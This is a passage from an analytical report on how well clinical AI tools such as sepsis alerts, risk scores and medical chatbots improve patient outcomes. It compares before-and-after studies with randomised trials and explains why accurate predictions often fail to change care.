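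Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. But most of version 2's alerts are still false. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than Oregon's, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Thresholds also varied so much between sites that a hospital using another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

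The study probably makes version 2 look better than it is. The model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before they had one. At Michigan, that removed 30% of cases. If those cases had counted as missed, the model would have caught 42% of sepsis cases there instead of 60%.

The other problem is that the study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so it left out anyone whose sepsis they never treated. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can also help create the case it predicted. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after version 2 went live, which suggests this effect was small. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the alerts saved lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 healthcare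 organisations still used version 1.

### Before-and-after studies and fast responders

TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins, asks staff to record whether they agree with each alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that staff recorded an assessment for 89% of its 31,591 alerts over two years and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they assessed. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of TREWS at five hospitals that used it to monitor 590,736 patients. Their analysis, described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die than the others in the analysis.

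The study compared patients whose alerts got fast and slow responses. All of them had an alert, so the comparison can't show how they would have fared without TREWS. Staff may also respond faster to patients who were likely to do better anyway. Suppose that 500 patients have textbook symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and another 500 have vague symptoms and a 20% risk. If staff quickly confirm 80% of the first group's alerts and 40% of the second's, mortality will be 13.3% after a fast response and 17.5% after a slow one, even if speed makes no difference. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, but they could adjust only for what the hospital had recorded. Staff may instead respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, which could bias the comparison against fast responses.

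*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied COMPOSER, a neural network that two emergency departments in San Diego introduced in December 2022. It has an AUROC of about 0.94 and withholds a prediction when a case is too unlike its training data. In the 23 months before the launch, 10.3% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with 9.5% in the five months after. That difference would not be statistically significant in a simple test.

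The study's main result is a larger fall of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives saved. It compares the 9.5% death rate with a statistical forecast that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER. The forecast allowed for season, patient numbers, age and severity. A forecast above the earlier death rate of 10.3% is reasonable, because the five months ran from December to April and patients with sepsis tend to do worse in winter. But more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the gap between the forecast and the earlier rate. Using the earlier rate as the comparison would give about 9 lives saved.

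For six months before launching COMPOSER, the hospitals surveyed and trained nurses and revised the alert with them, which may have improved sepsis care even without the model. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites. Both departments used COMPOSER, so the researchers could not compare them with a hospital that did not use it during the same months.

A before-and-after study can also mislead if the alert changes who receives the diagnosis. The two departments went from about 7.2 patients with sepsis a day to 7.9, an increase of about 11%. Winter may explain the increase, but an alert can also cause one by prompting doctors to test and treat milder infections. Suppose the hospitals used to see 1,000 patients with sepsis, of whom 103 died, and now also count 110 milder cases, of whom 2 die. Mortality falls from 10.3% to 9.5% even though the alert saved no one. The typical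 patient was about as ill after the launch as before, which is some evidence against this explanation.

### Randomised trials

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of the first version of Epic's sepsis model in the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The model scored every adult patient, but a patient's internal ID number determined whether staff saw the alert. If so, the system put a flag on the department's tracking board and notified a pharmacist. If not, it recorded the alert silently. Both groups consisted of patients the model had flagged, so a change in who was diagnosed could not distort the comparison. The fuller results below come from *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021).

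| | Alert shown (285 patients) | Alert hidden (313 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Median time from alert to antibiotic order | 0.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Median time from order to first dose | 0.4 hours | 0.7 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 |
| Died in hospital | 13 (4.6%) | 25 (8.0%) |
| Died within 28 days | 17 (6.0%) | 31 (9.9%) |

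The differences in treatment times and in days alive and out of hospital were statistically significant, but the differences in deaths were not. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in hospital deaths runs from about 7 percentage points fewer with the alert to 0.4 points more. Doctors gave antibiotics to about the same share of patients in both groups, so the alert sped up treatment but did not make it more common.

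Kijpaisalratana and colleagues (2024) ran a cluster-randomised trial, which randomises groups of patients instead of individuals, in the emergency department of one hospital in Thailand. Their model had an AUROC of 0.93. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that 68.4% of 256 patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had the alert, compared with 60.1% of 318 patients without it. The median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter with the alert, at 46 minutes instead of 50.

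A larger trial in children found no benefit. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes a stepped-wedge trial, in which four paediatric emergency departments started using an alert one after another in random order. The alert used machine learning to identify children likely to go into septic shock. Among 1,331 visits by children with suspected sepsis, 39.0% of those in the alert group received antibiotics and fluids within an hour, compared with 38.9% of the others. Rates of shock also did not differ significantly, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Staff said the alert was valuable, and the departments were still using it six months later.

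The strongest randomised evidence on deaths comes from a trial of an alert that doesn't use machine learning. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues tested an alert based on qSOFA, a score that uses only breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2024). They introduced it in random order on 45 wards at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Patients on wards with the alert had significantly lower in-hospital mortality over 90 days, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024).

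In a stepped-wedge trial, most patients without the alert come from the early months and most patients with it come from the later months, so the analysis has to separate the alert's effect from other changes over time. That was harder than usual here because the trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, through the first waves of COVID-19. The alert may also have done harm. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* reports more kidney replacement therapy with the alert, and more infections with *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics. The MetroHealth trial found no difference in *C. difficile* diagnoses, and Boussina and colleagues did not study patients who turned out not to have sepsis.

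### Faster antibiotics and fewer deaths

Most of these studies found faster treatment, but that doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* associates each hour of delay with a 4% increase in mortality. If that is a relative increase and the delay causes it, the 42 minutes saved at MetroHealth would reduce mortality by about 3%, from 8.0% to roughly 7.8%. The trial recorded 4.6%, so most of the drop must be due to chance or to some benefit of the alert other than earlier antibiotics. The four minutes saved in Thailand would have almost no effect on deaths.

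The COMPOSER result is hard to explain by faster antibiotics alone. Its 17% relative fall in mortality would require antibiotics to arrive more than four hours sooner. The share of patients who received them within the three-hour limit rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 21 patients, and the researchers credit COMPOSER with saving 22. Some patients may have received antibiotics earlier within that limit. Other parts of care may also have helped, since more patients received enough fluids. Even so, the benefit seems too large for the changes in treatment that Boussina and colleagues measured.

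The PHANTASi trial, described in *Towards Understanding the Effective Use of Antibiotics for Sepsis*, tested earlier antibiotics directly, without a prediction model. It randomised 2,672 patients with suspected sepsis to receive antibiotics in the ambulance or after reaching hospital. The ambulance group received them 96 minutes sooner, a bigger reduction in delay than either adult emergency-department trial achieved, but did not have significantly fewer deaths within 28 days. Speed may still matter, because at 4% an hour, 96 minutes would reduce mortality by only about 6% in relative terms, too little for a trial of that size to detect.

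Trials of sepsis alerts can be too small to detect a fall in deaths. COMPOSER was estimated to reduce mortality from 11.4% to 9.5%. To have an 80% chance of a significant result for an effect that size, a trial would need about 4,000 patients in each group, which would take one hospital four and a half years at MetroHealth's enrollment rate. The two adult emergency-department trials had about 600 patients each, so their failure to show fewer deaths is weak evidence against the roll-out studies.

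Pooled reviews have enough patients but share the design weaknesses of the studies they include. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used alerts. Tarabichi points out that most of the evidence for such systems comes from before-and-after studies, and that recorded sepsis mortality tends to fall over time anyway, perhaps because doctors diagnose more mild cases.

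### The response attached to the alert

The first version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023, a sign of alert fatigue, among other problems. In a trial at MetroHealth, the same model led to faster treatment. Tarabichi gives several reasons for the difference. MetroHealth used the model only in the emergency department, where a larger share of alerts were correct, and judged it by a different definition of sepsis. The trial also measured how much the alert helped doctors, whereas the Michigan study mainly measured how well the model predicted sepsis.

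MetroHealth also prepared for the alert by running the model silently for nine months. The model fired before the first dose of antibiotics in 54% of cases, so it could often give doctors useful warning. The hospital then gave pharmacists a part in the response. The trial's results allow a rough estimate of how much the pharmacists helped. With the alert, the median time from alert to order fell by 0.8 hours and the median time from order to first dose by 0.3 hours. About a quarter of the time saved therefore came after a doctor had decided to treat, when a better prediction could no longer help. Pharmacists may have sped up the orders too, but the trial can't separate their effect from the flag's because the hospital introduced both together.

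*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the Saudi trial's protocol, required the system to notify the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both the nurse and a physician to acknowledge the alert. Better communication between nurses and doctors may therefore explain part of the trial's benefit. qSOFA is a weak predictor, and the machine-learning model in the Thai study was significantly better at identifying sepsis. But the Saudi trial was far larger than the others and took place on wards, so its result doesn't show that a hospital should choose qSOFA over a better model.

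How often staff act on an alert can matter more than how accurate the model is. If an alert catches 82% of sepsis cases, as TREWS did, and staff act on 89% of its alerts, 73% of patients with sepsis get a response. If staff act on only 13%, that falls to 11%, and even a model that caught every case would raise it only to 13%. Rogers (2023), in *Optimizing the Implementation of Clinical Predictive Models to Minimize National Costs*, simulated sepsis alerts with different levels of accuracy and compliance, and found that compliance significantly affected the alerts' net benefit.

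Responding attentively to an alert is not enough if it tells staff little they don't know, or if treatment is already fast. In Thailand, the typical patient received antibiotics within 50 minutes without the alert, so there was little to gain. In the paediatric trial, only 39% of children received full treatment within an hour, which left room to improve, but the alert did not change what staff did.

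None of these trials varied the model and the response separately. A hospital could do so by notifying pharmacists about every flagged patient and randomising which of two models flags patients, or by using one model and randomising whether pharmacists are notified. MetroHealth's figures suggest that a quarter of the time saved comes from the response, but the response's share of the benefit will remain uncertain until someone runs such a trial.

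## Randomised trials of accurate models

A validation study compares a model's scores with what happened to patients. A randomised trial gives only some patients' doctors access to the scores, then compares outcomes between the two groups of patients. Chance determines who gets access, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the access.

That difference reflects the whole chain from score to outcome. Roughly,

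fall in bad outcomes = share of patients whose care changes × average benefit of the change

The most informative trials record both what staff did with the output and what happened to patients, because validation measures neither.

### Risk scores that rarely changed care

The MARS-ED trial tested a score called RISKINDEX in the emergency department of Maastricht University Medical Center in the Netherlands. The score uses age, sex and routine laboratory results to estimate a patient's risk of dying within 31 days. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* reports that the score had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.98 at three other hospitals.

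ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports results for 1,303 adults. Doctors saw the score for 644 and treated the other 659 without it. The score's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for doctors' own ratings of how worried they were, how ill the patient seemed and whether the patient's death would surprise them. The score was higher than the doctor expected for 27% of patients and lower for 25%, or about 330 patients in total. Doctors changed the treatment plan for one patient. Forty-five patients died in each group.

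The trial was too small to detect a modest effect on deaths, but a larger trial would probably be pointless because only one plan changed. Even if that change had saved a life, mortality would have fallen by only 1 in 644, or 0.16 percentage points. Detecting such a small fall from a death rate of 6.9% would take more than 400,000 patients in each group.

Part of the explanation is that doctors saw the score only after they had fully assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan. This let the researchers compare the score with unaided judgement, but gave it little chance to influence the doctors. Doctors also can't tell from a risk of death alone which treatment to give. One patient with a 30% risk may need a different antibiotic, another a bed in intensive care, and another a conversation about dying.

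REVEAL-HF, a larger trial of 3,124 patients at four Yale hospitals, had a similar result (Ahmad, Desai and colleagues, 2022, *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure*). For patients randomised to the alert group, the electronic record showed doctors the predicted risk of dying within a year, and doctors decided how to respond. In that group, 38.9% of patients died within a year or returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 39.3% of the others. The trial was large enough to make it unlikely that the alerts lowered this rate by more than about four percentage points. Doctors also prescribed heart failure drugs, implanted defibrillators and referred patients to palliative care at similar rates in both groups.

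Attaching a recommendation to the score may not be enough to improve outcomes either. A model at Vanderbilt University's children's hospital predicted which patients would develop a blood clot, with an AUROC of about 0.90 in earlier testing. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis* (Walker et al., 2023) reports a trial of the model across 17,427 hospital stays. In the model group, specialists reviewed the children at high predicted risk and recommended a blood thinner to their doctors when it seemed suitable. The doctors followed this advice for 74 of 287 children (25.8%). The rate of clots did not differ significantly between the groups.

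Those 74 children accounted for less than 1% of the roughly 8,700 stays in the model group. If each had a 10% risk of a clot and the drug halved it, the advice would have prevented about four clots, compared with about 14 if doctors had always followed it. The doctors who declined were not necessarily wrong, since blood thinners can cause serious bleeding. A doctor who would give one only at a 15% risk of a clot would be right to withhold it from a child with a 10% risk. The trial can't show whether the specialists or the doctors had the better threshold.

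### Correct alerts and a signal of harm

An alert can be correct and still leave some patients worse off. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, studied 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often overlook. The software applied the standard definition, a rise in the blood level of a waste product called creatinine, and did not forecast injuries, so an alert could be wrong only if the laboratory result was wrong.

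Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% in the usual-care group. The results differed greatly between hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, which treated 765 of the patients, 15.6% of the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the usual-care group. The alert group there had about 27 more deaths than it would have had at the usual-care rate.

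Nobody knows what caused the extra deaths. Doctors who received alerts changed some of their care, but those changes did not appear to account for the deaths. Chance could explain the gap, because researchers who compare several groups of hospitals will sometimes find a large gap in one of them. But a gap this large would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000 if the alerts made no difference there. A hospital might have installed such an alert without a trial, assuming that true information could do no harm.

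### Chatbots that did well alone

When members of the public ask a chatbot about symptoms, no doctor checks the output before they act on it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomised 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally consult. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes it as the largest user study of language models for public medical decisions. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage (Reuters, 2026). Participants had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek.

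| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than the control group on either task. Their diagnostic accuracy was about 60 percentage points lower than that of the models tested alone. In 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, people often gave the model incomplete or wrong information, and the model sometimes gave misleading information back, according to Nature Asia (2026). When the researchers tested the models alone, they supplied the whole scenario at once, but a person with a headache may not know that its sudden onset matters.

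The right-hand column of the table shows that even with the full scenario, the models chose the right level of care only a little more than half of the time, a weakness that users did not cause. The level of care matters more to a patient than the diagnosis, because someone who knows to call an ambulance doesn't need to know the name of the disease. A developer who reported only the 94.9% would have missed both problems.

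Participants acted out written scenarios, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms better or try harder. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, are now old. A newer model might ask for the missing details, but only a test with users would show whether it does. Bean and colleagues found that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated conversations predicted the failures they saw.

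Doctors may gain almost as little from a model as the public does, even though they can judge its answers better. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. Their median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with the model and 74% without it. Goh and colleagues, who published the trial in 2024, also gave the cases to the model alone. It scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it, but the doctors who had access to it mostly did not adopt its better answers.

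### Decision support in Kenyan clinics

A randomised trial tested a language model in routine care at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private company, around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of the patients. The tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check their notes as they type and warns them about possible mistakes, with a red alert for the most serious. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a child whom a clinician named Njeri would have sent home but referred to a specialist because of the tool.

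Cases like this show that the tool can help, but not how often it helps or misleads. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,347 of their patients for 14 days. An expert panel judged that treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

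After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the researchers instead estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. That amounts to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the tool group and 24 in the other group, while another had 90 and 585. If clinics with more patients in the tool group also had sicker patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. The adjusted estimate is probably the better one, but it is weak evidence of benefit because its direction depends on the adjustment.

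The tool also had little room to improve outcomes. Treatment failed in 2% of control patients, so even a perfect tool could have prevented only 20 failures per 1,000. Most patients had infections, many of which clear up whatever the clinician does.

Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4%. Better advice could correct at most the roughly 8% of alerts where the advice was rated neutral or worse, whereas clinicians did not fully follow the advice in about 80%.

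The tool improved the written record. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts strongly approved of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the tool. But both the tool and the experts assessed what clinicians wrote, so part of this gain may come from better writing rather than better treatment. The prescribing data fit that explanation. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it, and the trial found no significant difference in the share treated correctly.

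An earlier study of nearly the same tool at Penda has the same ambiguity. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered about 40,000 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. Reviewers identified these errors from the notes. Patients did not do noticeably better in the later trial, although a reader of the earlier study alone would have expected them to.

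AI Consult might still be worth using. It cost about $0.04 per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15. Agweyu and colleagues caution that this comparison leaves out the other costs of running the system.

### Trials that found a benefit

In Taiwan, a model that reads electrocardiograms appears to have saved lives. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, randomised 15,965 patients under the care of 39 doctors. In the alert group, the patient's doctor received a warning if the model classified an electrocardiogram as high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. That is seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly one to 13.

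The pattern of deaths supports a causal effect. Doctors received warnings only about high-risk traces, and mainly patients with those traces benefited. Their risk of death fell by 31%, and they received more intensive care than high-risk patients in the control group. The size of the effect is less certain. A trial would need about 12,000 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of seven deaths per 1,000, and this one had about 8,000 per group. When a trial of this size gives a significant result, the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

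CONCERN, a warning system for hospital wards, uses nurses' behaviour as evidence that a patient is getting worse. Nurses who are worried about a patient check vital signs more often and write more comments. In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti and colleagues (2025) randomised 74 wards in two US health systems and compared 60,893 hospital stays over a year. On wards with CONCERN, patients' risk of death at any given time was 36% lower and their stays were 11% shorter, but they were 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care.

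The unplanned transfers here more likely show that staff acted on the warnings and moved patients who would otherwise have stayed on the ward, although hospitals usually treat such transfers as a sign that staff missed something. Much of what the model detects is a nurse's concern, so part of the benefit may come from alerting the rest of the team to one nurse's worry. But 36% is a very large effect for a warning system, several times the 7.5% fall in sepsis on the same wards. It needs confirming elsewhere before other hospitals count on a similar effect.

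*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* describes a trial in ambulance dispatch that found a smaller benefit. When ambulances were short and several low-priority patients were waiting, dispatchers chose who went first. Those given a risk score chose the patient whose vital signs proved worst in 68.3% of cases, compared with 62.5% for those without one. The odds ratio was 1.28 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63), which is borderline significant. The researchers estimated that it would have been 1.56 if dispatchers had always followed the score. They also cite an earlier trial by Blomberg and colleagues, who found that alerts for cardiac arrest during emergency calls had no effect and attributed this to nurses not acting on them.

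In all three successful trials, the output was relevant to a decision that staff had not yet made, and they could act on it in a familiar way. A dispatcher can use a score that ranks the waiting patients to decide who gets the ambulance. A doctor warned about a heart trace can order closer monitoring or move the patient to intensive care. In MARS-ED, by contrast, the doctor already had a plan, and in REVEAL-HF the predicted event might be months away.

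This explanation was formed by looking back at a few trials whose results were already known. The Vanderbilt trial doesn't fit it well, since doctors there received specific advice they could have acted on the same day. The kidney alerts were also timely. The biggest difference between those trials and the successful ones is the treatment. Kidney injury has few effective treatments beyond removing the cause, and blood thinners carry a risk that doctors were unwilling to take with children.

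Another way to make sure that an alert leads to action is to bypass the ward staff. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues in which alerts went automatically to the rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse. The team responded more often and fewer patients died. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the hospital could explain the fall in deaths.

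| Trial | Size | What people did with the output | Main result | Link that failed or held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS-ED | 1,303 patients | Changed 1 of 644 plans | 45 deaths in each group | Failed between score and decision |
| REVEAL-HF | 3,124 patients | Treated both groups alike | 38.9% against 39.3% died or were readmitted | Failed between score and decision |
| Vanderbilt blood clots | 17,427 stays | Followed 25.8% of the advice | No significant difference in clots | Failed between advice and treatment |
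| Kidney injury alerts | 6,030 patients | Changed some care | 21.3% against 20.9% had a bad outcome; more deaths at two hospitals | Failed between care and outcome |
| Chatbots for the public | 1,298 people | Left out details and did not use correct answers | No better than usual sources | Failed in the conversation |
| AI Consult in Kenya | 9,347 patients | Fully followed 19.5% of red alerts | 2.2% against 2.0% treatment failure | Notes improved, treatment changed little |
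| Heart traces in Taiwan | 15,965 patients | Gave flagged patients more intensive care | 3.6% against 4.3% died | Held |
| CONCERN | 60,893 stays | Moved more patients to intensive care | 36% lower risk of death | Held |
| Ambulance dispatch | Nearly four years of calls | Followed the score part of the time | Sickest patient first in 68.3% against 62.5% | Held as far as the dispatch decision |

### What reviews of AI trials leave out

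Failures are more common in this set of trials than in the published record as a whole. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 trials, and 70 of them (81%) reported a positive result on their main measure. That figure alone would suggest that most AI tools help patients.

Two features of the trials make this conclusion doubtful. Many took place in endoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor looks for them, and the main measure was often how many growths the doctor found. Success on this measure shows that the output changed what the doctor noticed, but not that patients lived longer. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, found only one randomised trial whose main result was lower mortality, the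 Taiwanese one.

The other problem is publication bias. Researchers and journals are often less interested in a trial that finds nothing, and a company has little reason to publicise a failed test of its own product. Suppose researchers completed 175 trials, 70 of them positive, and published all the positive ones but only 16 of the other 105. Of the 86 published trials, 81% would be positive, although the true share was 40%. Nobody knows how many trials are missing, but the published success rate can be high even if a tool fails more often than it works. Registering every trial before it starts would let reviewers count the missing ones.

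Most evaluations do not include a trial. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* found that most studies of AI in emergency triage, where staff decide which patients to see first, still measure only prediction. One of the few exceptions it found evaluated a system by Tsai and colleagues that flagged patients who would need an electrocardiogram within two hours. Staff missed fewer of these tests and detected more heart rhythm problems that needed treatment. The flag named the test to order, so staff did not have to work out how to respond.

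### How often the model flags, and who sees it

A trial's result also depends on how the researchers set it up. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) studied a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge deciding on bail saw a risk score for every second defendant. The trial's analysis assumed that seeing scores in some cases did not affect how the judge decided others. Raji and Liu argue this is unlikely, because people adjust how much they trust advice as they gain experience with it.

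They describe three ways in which this could happen. People may follow advice more when they see it in a larger share of cases, because it becomes part of their routine. They may follow it less when it flags too many people as high risk, because they can respond to only so many. And they may follow it less after seeing it make mistakes. The first two models can be written as

J = b + a × (share of cases with a score)

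J = b − a × (share of cases with a high-risk flag)

where J is the chance that a judge follows the advice when it conflicts with the judge's own view, b is the starting level and a is how strongly experience changes it.

Under these formulas, a trial can underestimate or overestimate the effect of introducing scores for every case. In the first formula, a judge with b = 0.3 and a = 0.4 follows 50% of conflicting advice in a trial that shows scores for half of the cases. The same judge follows 70% once the court introduces scores for every case, so the trial underestimates the effect. In the second formula, a judge who tires of flags might have b = 0.5 and a = 0.4. If the score flags 60% of defendants, this judge sees a flag in 30% of cases during the trial and follows 38% of conflicting advice. With scores for every case, the judge sees a flag in 60% of cases and follows 26% of conflicting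 advice, so the trial overestimates the effect by almost half.

Raji and Liu then simulated how these habits would change the results of the Wisconsin trial. Lowering the cut-off for a high-risk label made the algorithm flag more defendants and reduced the score's measured effect on decisions. Changing how cases with scores were divided among judges altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The direction of these results follows from the assumed behaviour, and nobody has observed real judges following the formulas. But the assumption about frequent flags agrees with the evidence on alert fatigue, and the simulations show that it could matter a lot in practice.

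Checking whether one case affected the next can't rule out the problem. The Wisconsin researchers ran this check by reshuffling the order of the cases and found no significant effect. But reshuffling doesn't change the overall share of cases with a score, so the test could not detect a judge who had formed a habit based on that share.

MARS-ED, REVEAL-HF and the Taiwanese trial randomised patients, so the same doctors could treat some patients with the output and others without it. If a warning about one patient made those doctors more careful with the next, the trials underestimated the benefit. The remedy is to randomise the people who make decisions, so that some see the output for all of their cases and others for none. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinical officers to stop them from applying what they learned from the tool to patients in the control group. The CONCERN trial randomised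 whole wards. The drawback of randomising decision-makers is that there are fewer of them, and randomising 103 clinicians is less likely to produce balanced groups than randomising thousands of patients, as the imbalance between clinics in Kenya shows.

### Whether trials are too slow, too small and too local

Developers object that trials can't keep up with AI. The ambulance trial ran for nearly four years. The Kenyan trial enrolled patients between April and July 2025 and appeared in a journal a year later, by which time OpenAI had released several better models than the one it tested. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time.

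The delay matters most when a trial fails because the model was wrong. In most of the trials without benefit, the model was accurate enough and the problem came later, in the conversation, the decision or the treatment. Even if a newer version of RISKINDEX had an AUROC of 0.90, doctors would still see its output after they had made their plans. Trials can also be fast. One in Kenya enrolled more than 9,000 patients in twelve weeks. A hospital that assigns alerts by patients' ID numbers, as MetroHealth did in its sepsis trial, can replace the model and keep randomising.

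The objection that these trials are too small is harder to answer. Serious outcomes are rare in many settings, so a small trial that finds no difference may have missed a real one. An analysis shared with the Kenyan researchers suggested that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths. A small trial can still measure whether clinicians act differently, which can rule out a large benefit to patients but can't establish one. When doctors change one plan in 644, a small trial is enough to conclude that the score will not save many lives as the hospital is using it. When clinicians write better notes, as in Kenya, it still takes a large trial to find out whether patients benefit.

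Even a large trial tests one model in one workflow with one group of staff. The kidney alerts had different results at hospitals in the same health system using the same software. Agweyu and colleagues think the tool tested in Kenya may have had less to improve because Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them regular feedback. A clinic with weaker supervision might gain more, or its staff might follow bad advice more readily.

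A hospital that wants to apply a trial's result to its own patients can start by estimating how much the model would change their care. Suppose a warning leads doctors at one hospital to move 10 of every 100 flagged patients to intensive care, and each move lowers the patient's risk of death by 20 percentage points. The warning then prevents two deaths per 100 flagged patients. At a second hospital that already moves eight of those ten patients without a warning, the same model and equally good doctors would prevent only 0.4. A hospital with no free intensive care beds would prevent none. Each hospital can estimate how many extra moves the warning would cause by running the model silently for a few months and checking what staff did for the patients it would have flagged.

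## Predicting who is at risk versus who will benefit

In the last example, every move to intensive care lowered a patient's risk of death by the same 20 percentage points. Most actions help some people much more than others, and a risk score alone does not show who they are. Finding them takes two predictions for each person: the risk if nobody acts and the risk if somebody does. The benefit of acting is the difference:

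benefit = risk without action − risk with action

Risk targeting means choosing people by their risk if no action is taken, and effect targeting means choosing them by how much they would benefit from the action. The two rules can pick different people. Suppose a clinic can treat 100 of its 300 patients, who fall into three groups of 100.

| Group | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Events prevented by treating all 100 |
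|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 80% | 78% | 2 |
| Medium risk | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| Low risk | 5% | 4% | 1 |

Risk targeting would give the treatment to the high-risk group and prevent 2 events. Choosing patients at random would prevent 6 on average, and effect targeting would prevent 15. A more accurate risk model would not help the clinic, because the risks in the table are already exact. The high-risk patients may be too ill for this treatment to work, and the low-risk patients have little to gain from it.

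A patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, so nobody can observe both their risk with it and their risk without it. Researchers instead estimate the benefit by randomising the treatment and comparing similar patients who did and did not receive it. The average benefit among similar patients is the conditional average treatment effect, and a model that predicts it is an uplift model.

Old records may not show the risk without treatment either. If the clinic had always treated its medium-risk group, a model trained on its records would predict a 25% risk for those patients. Doctors might conclude that such patients don't need the treatment and stop giving it, which would raise their risk to 40%. This is why van Amsterdam and colleagues warn against building a model without considering how doctors treated the patients in the data.

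### Experiments that compared the two rules

Before the 2021 trial of kidney-injury alerts, researchers had tested similar alerts at the University of Pennsylvania. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* reports that the trial randomised 2,393 adults and found no overall difference in kidney function, dialysis or deaths after seven days. A reanalysis of 2,278 patients suggests that the alerts may have helped some and harmed others.

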